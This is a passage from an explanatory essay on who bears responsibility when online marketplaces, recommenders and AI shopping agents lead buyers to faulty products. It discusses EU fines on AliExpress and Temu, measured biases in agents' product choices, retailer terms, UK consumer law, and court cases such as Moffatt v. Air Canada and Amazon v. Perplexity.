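visits to an illegal listing = visits per day × days online

Suppose a listing for a dangerous charger gets 50 visits a day from searches and 450 from recommendations. Over 20 days, it gets 10,000 visits. It would get 1,000 if the site stopped recommending it on the first day, or if the site kept recommending it but took it down after two days.

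The first calculation assumes that nobody who missed the recommendation would find the charger another way. In the Amazon browsing study, at least three quarters of clicks on recommendations would probably have happened anyway. At that rate, ending the recommendations would reduce visits only to 7,750, and removing the charger faster would be much more effective. The true figure may be somewhere in between, since a marketplace sells many similar chargers and a shopper who doesn't see this one may choose another.

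A platform can stop recommending a product on weaker evidence than it should have for removing the listing, because removal may ruin an honest seller. For example, it could stop promoting a charger after two complaints about overheating, while it has the charger tested.

AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal (DW, 2026). The company said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" and recent improvements, according to a statement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*. It isn't clear whether AliExpress has filed the appeal or submitted the action plan that was due on 20 October.

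AliExpress's size partly excuses it, because any marketplace with so many sellers will have some illegal products. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says in the Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) that "scale is not an excuse". She goes a little too far, since the DSA requires only reasonable and proportionate measures. But size is a much better excuse for failing to find a dangerous toy than for leaving it on sale for weeks after finding it.

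### What an injured buyer gets from a fine

The Commission can demand a platform's risk reports and internal data and compare them with its own test purchases. The families suing Amazon have to obtain such records through litigation, years after the deaths. A Commission order to correct a marketplace's design can also protect millions of people who would never sue, including those who haven't yet bought anything. And the Commission doesn't have to decide whether a particular buyer was careless.

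Enforcement isn't fast, though. The AliExpress investigation opened in March 2024 and took more than two years to produce a fine. The Temu investigation took 19 months, and Temu's new risk assessment isn't due until nine months after the fine.

A fine also doesn't compensate anyone. The money goes to the EU's budget, and even if the Commission shared the fine among Temu's 130 million European users, each would get about €1.54. The man with the burned kitchen would need a separate claim. Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a platform's breach of the Act, but he would have to prove that a proper risk assessment would have kept the charger from reaching him, which would be very hard. A claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive looks more promising, if he can find a manufacturer able to pay.

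The fines also wouldn't prove that his charger was illegal. IP Helpdesk's *EU fines AliExpress EUR550 million over illegal product risks* (2026) notes that the AliExpress decision concerns how the company handled systemic risks and doesn't rule on whether individual listings infringed trade marks or similar rights. The same reasoning applies to a single charger.

Article 32 of the DSA is of more practical use to him. It requires a marketplace that learns it has sold an illegal product to tell everyone who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details, and to explain how they can seek redress. A warning might have persuaded him to unplug the charger, but it overheated within a week, so the marketplace would have had to know about the danger already or find out very quickly to warn him in time.

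His complaint could help later buyers. The Dutch consumer and competition regulator, ACM, stresses in its announcement *European Commission imposes fine of 550 million euros on AliExpress* that user reports remain important to such investigations.

### Shoppers' control over recommendations

Transparency and opt-outs are meant to give shoppers some control. AliExpress has promised to let users opt out of personalisation and to explain more clearly how it ranks products, according to CADE's *AliExpress agrees to binding EU rules on data and transparency*. The Commission made these promises binding in June 2025, which settled part of the investigation that later led to AliExpress's fine. An independent trustee monitors them. Jahangir (2026) explains in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that the Commission was still investigating the transparency of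 Temu's recommenders when it fined the company. In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said it had opened a similar investigation of Shein, another large online retailer, in February 2026.

Neither AliExpress nor Temu appears to have published how many shoppers use an opt-out. The number is probably small, because people tend to keep default settings and few read a shop's terms before making a small purchase.

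The change could be substantial for those who do opt out. In the Alibaba experiment, customers who lost personalised recommendations clicked on far fewer recommendations and searched more. This is the closest available evidence, but Alibaba chose those customers at random, and people who deliberately opt out may already prefer searching.

Opting out of profiling gives a shopper valuable control over how the platform uses his data, but it does little for his safety. A recommender without profiling might show everyone the best-selling products, and a dangerous charger may sell very well because it is cheap. The platform can also list what other people bought with a charger without using the shopper's own history, so that list would probably remain after he opts out. Transparency doesn't give him human oversight either, since knowing that sales count most in a ranking won't help him notice bad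 wiring.

The shopper may gain more from changes that don't require him to find a setting. On 26 November 2026 Temu made separate promises under consumer law, which the European Commission described in *Temu commits to complying with EU consumer protection rules* (2026). It agreed to end pressure messages such as "almost sold out", stop forcing visitors to play games like "spin the wheel" before they can shop, check reviews for fakes before publishing them, and pay refunds within 14 days. Without the pressure messages, a shopper has more time to compare chargers, and he might learn from more honest reviews that one overheats.

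## AI shopping assistants that can also buy

A shopping agent is an AI assistant that can pick a product and pay for it, while an ordinary recommender leaves both steps to the shopper. As an agent takes over more of the purchase, the shopper sees less before paying. In the United States, Walmart's customers can buy its products inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature places orders on other companies' websites, according to *AI shopping agents*, a guide by the law firm CMS.

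### One charger, three ways to buy it

In the hypothetical house fire, the man bought his charger on a shop's suggestion. Suppose he had asked an AI assistant instead. It might only suggest a charger, prepare an order for him to confirm, or buy one itself within limits he had set earlier.

| Degree of control | What the assistant does | What the shopper does | What he can check before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
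| Suggestion | Names one or more chargers and gives reasons | Goes to a shop and orders one | The listing, the price, the seller, the reviews and rival chargers |
| Prepared order | Picks a charger and fills in the address and payment | Presses "confirm" | The summary on the screen, and the listing if he opens it |
| Limits set beforehand | Picks a charger and pays | Sets a maximum price and other conditions | Only his own instructions |

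Someone buying a charger online can't examine its wiring, however much of the purchase the AI assistant handles. But if the assistant only suggests a charger, the buyer has to visit the shop's page and may notice a review that mentions overheating. If the assistant prepares the order, its summary is enough to catch a wrong quantity or an old address. To learn about the charger itself, the buyer still has to open the listing, which is the work they hoped to avoid.

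In CMS's example of the third arrangement, a shopper asks for a blue men's T-shirt in size XL, from any store, for between £30 and £40, and lets the agent use his credit card. Listings normally give the colour, size and price, so the agent can follow those conditions fairly well, but it can't tell from a listing whether a charger is safe. Some users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, give it a prepaid card so that it can't overspend. A prepaid card would limit what the man lost on the charger, but it wouldn't reduce his losses in the kitchen.

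Purchases of this third kind are not yet readily available in Britain. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article from the consumer group Which?, Downes says this is largely because payment rules require a buyer's active consent at the point of sale.

### Rejected suggestions and regretted purchases

Shoppers reject about six in ten of the products that AI assistants suggest, according to research covered in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). The rate depends heavily on how many products an assistant shows, so it may not reflect caution. A man who needs one charger, sees five and buys one has rejected 80% of the suggestions, even if all five were good.

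The figure also doesn't separate good suggestions from bad ones. If an assistant makes 100 suggestions, ten of them bad, and shoppers reject 60, those 60 could include all ten bad products or none of them. The error formula needs the share of bad suggestions that people accept, which an overall rejection rate doesn't measure. A survey described in *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) found that some shoppers accept advice they later regret.

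*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment, published in August 2026, on how people react to a wrong suggestion. A team led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest first interviewed 25 consumers who had come across AI mistakes while shopping online. They then had 590 people from 15 European countries read a short scenario in which an assistant gave either an accurate recommendation or a made-up one. Participants rated how badly the assistant had failed their expectations, and the average score was 4.48 for the made-up recommendation and 2.18 for the accurate one.

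People who felt more let down were more sceptical, trusted the assistant less and were less inclined to buy the product or use the assistant again. Once the researchers accounted for the change in trust, the wrong answer had no clear direct effect on whether people intended to do either. Some participants saw a notice meant to make the system more transparent, but it didn't significantly soften their reaction to the error.

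The high scores suggest that participants could tell something was wrong, which a real shopper often can't do until the parcel arrives. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people do after discovering an error than of whether they would discover it, which the experiments with radiologists measured. Participants also volunteered online and only stated what they intended to do. A closer equivalent to the medical experiments would put a false specification into a working assistant's answer and count how many people ordered the product.

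### Biases in an agent's choices

If an agent picks the product, its own biases matter too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* measured them by having AI agents shop on a mock website while the researchers varied each product's position, price, rating and labels. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports the results as effects on a score, in a type of statistical model that turns scores into probabilities:

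P(agent picks a product) = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the products shown

Adding 1 to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen over any rival by e, or about 2.7. The researchers measured these effects in August 2025, using their default instructions.

| Feature of the product | Effect on its score | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" label | +1.897 | 6.7 |
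| Third column of the page instead of the second | +0.904 | 2.5 |
| Top row of the page | +0.344 | 1.4 |
| Price 10% higher | −0.209 | 0.81 |
| "Sponsored" label | −0.263 | 0.77 |
| Label warning that stock is low | −0.342 | 0.71 |

If eight chargers were equal in every way, the agent would pick each of them 12.5% of the time. Giving one the "Overall Pick" label would raise its chance to 49%. Giving it a "Sponsored" label instead would lower its chance to about 10%, and the seller would have to cut the price by about 11% to make up for it.

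Some of this behavior is sensible, since a careful person might also be wary of advertisements and of claims that stock is running out. A label such as "Overall Pick" may reflect information about a product that the agent doesn't have, but it also gives whoever awards it a great deal of power over what agents buy. Position is a poor reason to choose a product, because being in the third column doesn't make a charger any better.

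The biases also changed. Being in the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by 1.4 in August and 1.9 in September. Telling the agent to ignore position reduced the September figure to 1.5. When the researchers also told it to prioritise price, the top row became a slight disadvantage, and the "Overall Pick" charger's chance in the example fell from 56% to 16%. Shoppers can therefore correct some biases with instructions, but only if they know about them.

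Models have improved a lot since 2025, so these numbers are probably out of date. But a shopper who sees one choice at a time still can't tell that his agent favours a particular column. The company that supplies the agent can check for this by running thousands of test purchases before each update.

### Retailers' terms

Target, the American retailer, changed its terms in March 2026 to prepare for an assistant that runs on Gemini and can complete purchases. Under the new terms, Target treats anything the assistant orders as authorised by the customer, even if the assistant misunderstood them. Tech Newsday's *Target says customers are liable for purchases by its AI assistant* (2026) reports that Target doesn't guarantee the assistant "will act exactly as you intend in all circumstances" and expects customers to review everything it does.

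Walmart warns that its assistant, Sparky, can make errors, leave things out or misunderstand users. Target's terms go further and specify who pays for the order when something goes wrong.

One argument for Target's rule is that, without it, a customer could disown any purchase he regretted by claiming that the assistant had misunderstood him. But Target could check such claims by keeping a record of what he typed. If he asked for one charger and the assistant ordered ten, the record would show that the assistant had made the mistake, and there would be no reason to assume that he had authorised the other nine.

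Target lets customers return or exchange these purchases under its normal policy, so most mistakes, such as the wrong colour, should take some time to fix but cost little money. Returns don't help a customer whose charger catches fire before he can send it back. However, he isn't responsible for the fire just because a term makes him responsible for the order.

### A chatbot's wrong answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

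Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. According to its answer, he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower fare within 90 days. But the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel, and the airline refused him the refund.

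Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that harms them when they reasonably rely on it. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

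The chatbot's answer linked to the page with the correct policy, so Moffatt could have discovered the mistake before he paid. The tribunal still found it reasonable for him to rely on the answer, because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another. This is a good argument against expecting shoppers to verify whatever a retailer's assistant tells them.

However, the decision doesn't show that Target's terms would fail. It doesn't bind other courts, including American ones, and it was about a false statement, not an order the customer never intended. Air Canada also referred to its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part. A company that produced a clear term making the customer responsible would have a stronger defence, at least where consumer law allows such a term.

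### UK consumer law

British law limits such terms. CMS explains that under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that supplies a shopping agent can't exclude all its liability to consumers, and its other terms generally have to be fair and transparent. A British version of Target's rule would probably have to meet that requirement, though no court has yet considered one.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans unfair commercial practices, and CMS thinks it covers companies that design and run agents. Suppose an agent wrongly tells the man that a charger works with his phone, and he buys it for that reason. This is a misleading practice if the mistake would have led an average consumer to do the same. Failing to tell him that a seller had paid the agent to promote the charger could also be misleading. If the agent offers to buy a particular charger at a particular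 price, it must give him the product's main characteristics, the total price, the seller's identity and any right to cancel. Leaving these out can break the law even if nobody is harmed.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces these rules, addressed AI agents in March 2026. Downes reports that a retailer is responsible for its AI agent even if another company designed it, and that a breach can cost the retailer up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The CMA also suggests that an experienced person regularly review what the agent tells customers. This puts responsibility on the company, which can see many conversations, and demands much more of it than a warning that AI makes mistakes.

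Older rules fit shopping agents less well. The Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 require online sellers to give shoppers key information just before they order, and to label the order button so that shoppers know they will have to pay. These duties fall on the seller, which has no control over how somebody else's agent presents the order. If the agent buys without asking the shopper, the shopper won't see the information or the button before it orders.

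CMS suggests that it might be enough for the shop to give the information to the agent, as it would to a personal assistant shopping for a customer. That seems reasonable if the agent works only for the shopper, but much less so if it belongs to the shop or earns a commission, because the shopper would then depend on a party that gains from the sale to pass the information on.

### Refunds and card protection

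Shoppers in Britain can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery, so they can usually return something bought by mistake. Getting money back is harder if the shop is fraudulent or refuses a refund. Downes points out that it isn't clear who is responsible when a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini leads someone to a fraudulent shop or misrepresents a product.

It is also unclear whether the usual card protections apply to purchases made on an assistant's recommendation or inside an AI platform. Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company share the seller's liability if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents the product. It only covers items that cost between £100 and £30,000, so it wouldn't cover a cheap charger. Chargeback, which lets a bank reverse a card payment under the card network's rules, has no £100 minimum but isn't a legal right.

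Section 75 may not protect someone who buys through an AI assistant, for at least two reasons. It depends on a link between the shopper, the card company and the seller, and an AI platform that takes the payment and passes it on may break that link. And if the assistant misread an accurate listing, the seller hasn't misrepresented anything, so the card company may have no liability to share.

In the United States, federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. This protects someone whose card a thief has used. A shopper who gave his card to an AI agent would have trouble relying on this limit, even if the agent bought something he didn't want, because he had allowed the agent to use the card. Retailers' terms like Target's would make it even harder for him to argue that the purchase was unauthorised.

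### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

*Amazon v. Perplexity*, the best-known court case on shopping agents, is about whether an agent may access a shop's website when the customer wants it to but the shop objects. The case is not about bad advice or mistaken orders.

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose Assistant can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone and for refusing to stop (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred the Assistant from Amazon. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* quotes her finding that the Assistant probably had customers' permission to enter their accounts, but not Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit soon put her order on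 hold while Perplexity appealed.

On 4 August the judges cancelled the order. Rijo (2026) reports in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that, as the judges understood it, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the customer, using the Assistant as a tool, is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal anti-hacking law or California's version of it.

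The judges were also reluctant to interpret a criminal law broadly, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). If Perplexity had broken that law, customers who used the Assistant might have faced criminal liability for helping. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

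Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 21 September, in which Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that was inconsistent with data from its own servers. Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, and told its users that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

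The latest ruling favours Amazon. EPIC's *Bloomberg Law: Amazon Ruling Gives Online Retailers a Boost Against AI Shoppers* (2026) quotes its lawyer Megan Iorio calling a decision to allow anti-hacking claims "dangerous", because customers already have permission to do these things in their own accounts. This appears to be a decision on Amazon's amended complaint, which lets the claims continue but doesn't mean Amazon has proved them. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the August ruling, which depended on how the Assistant seemed to work on the evidence at that stage.

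None of these rulings decides who pays if the Assistant buys the wrong charger. Even if the customer is the one accessing the site, he isn't necessarily responsible for what the Assistant does there. The August opinion, quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* on Eric Goldman's blog, expressly leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including for negligence and similar claims. ZwillGen, a law firm, adds that the court didn't rule out that another developer might control its agent closely enough to be the one accessing a site.

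Agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf, partly supports holding the customer responsible. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that Amazon might do better to act against the customers who use agents, because a principal (the person an agent acts for) is liable for the agent's conduct. That rule mainly protects outsiders, such as the shop, and a human agent who carelessly buys the wrong thing may still owe the principal compensation. Software can't owe money, so the shopper's claim would have to be against the company that supplies it.

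Courts will probably ask which company or person deployed an agent and authorised what it did, according to the legal analysis PYMNTS summarises. That question will be harder to answer when a shopper's agent deals with a shop's agent, and each company can blame the other's software. In California, AB 316 would at least stop them from defending themselves by saying the AI acted on its own.

Amazon's concern about access involves advertising revenue as well as security. According to the same analysis, the power to shut out agents could protect a platform's advertising revenue at the expense of consumer choice. If agents count sponsorship against a product, as they did in the 2025 experiment, advertising space on Amazon is worth less when agents do the shopping.

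### When pressing "confirm" is a real decision

A shopper who presses "confirm" makes the final decision, and it is fair to hold him responsible for some mistakes. If he wanted one charger and the screen clearly showed ten, he could easily have prevented the error. For other mistakes, pressing the button is little evidence that he was at fault.

| What went wrong | Could he see it on the confirmation screen? | Who was better placed to prevent it |
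|---|---|---|
| The agent ordered ten chargers instead of one | Yes, if the screen showed the quantity | The shopper, though the agent's developer should have prevented it too |
| The agent misread the listing, and the charger doesn't fit his phone | Only if he opened the listing and understood it | The developer |
| A seller paid for the agent's recommendation | Only if the agent disclosed it | The developer |
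| The seller lied in the listing | No | The seller, and perhaps the shop |
| The charger's wiring is dangerous | No | The manufacturer, and perhaps the shop |

A fair confirmation screen would have to show the product, quantity, total price, seller and right to cancel, and disclose any payment for the recommendation. It should also flag anything in the order that differs from what he asked for, such as a charger that will arrive on Monday when he wanted it by Friday. The agent could mark which facts it copied from the listing and which it inferred, so that he knew which ones to check.

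He also needs enough time, which mostly means not being rushed by a countdown. CMS warns that a false timer next to a request to confirm could break British law. But most people won't check a small order carefully, however long they have. Suppose an agent gets 3% of orders wrong, and each mistake costs £10 in return fees and trouble. Checking an order then saves at most 30p on average. If the check takes two minutes, that is like working for £9 an hour, so he can reasonably confirm without looking. The company that supplies the agent can prevent errors far more cheaply than its customers can, because it can fix a fault once for all of them.

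He needs real alternatives, too. If the agent shows one charger with a "confirm" button, he can only accept it or start again. Two or three options, with their main differences listed, would let him compare. He should also be able to reject them all, search for himself and pay the usual way without losing any protection. None of this would reveal bad wiring, so even a very good confirmation screen couldn't make him responsible for the fire.

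When an agent buys within preset limits, the shopper doesn't confirm the purchase, and it would be unfair to treat his instructions as approval of whatever arrives. It is fair to hold him responsible for the limits, such as a maximum price he set too high. The agent could send him the details of each purchase straight away and let him cancel free of charge for a few hours before the shop dispatches the order. It could also let him require his confirmation for anything that might hurt someone if it were faulty, such as a charger or a child's car seat, while still buying products like washing-up liquid without asking.
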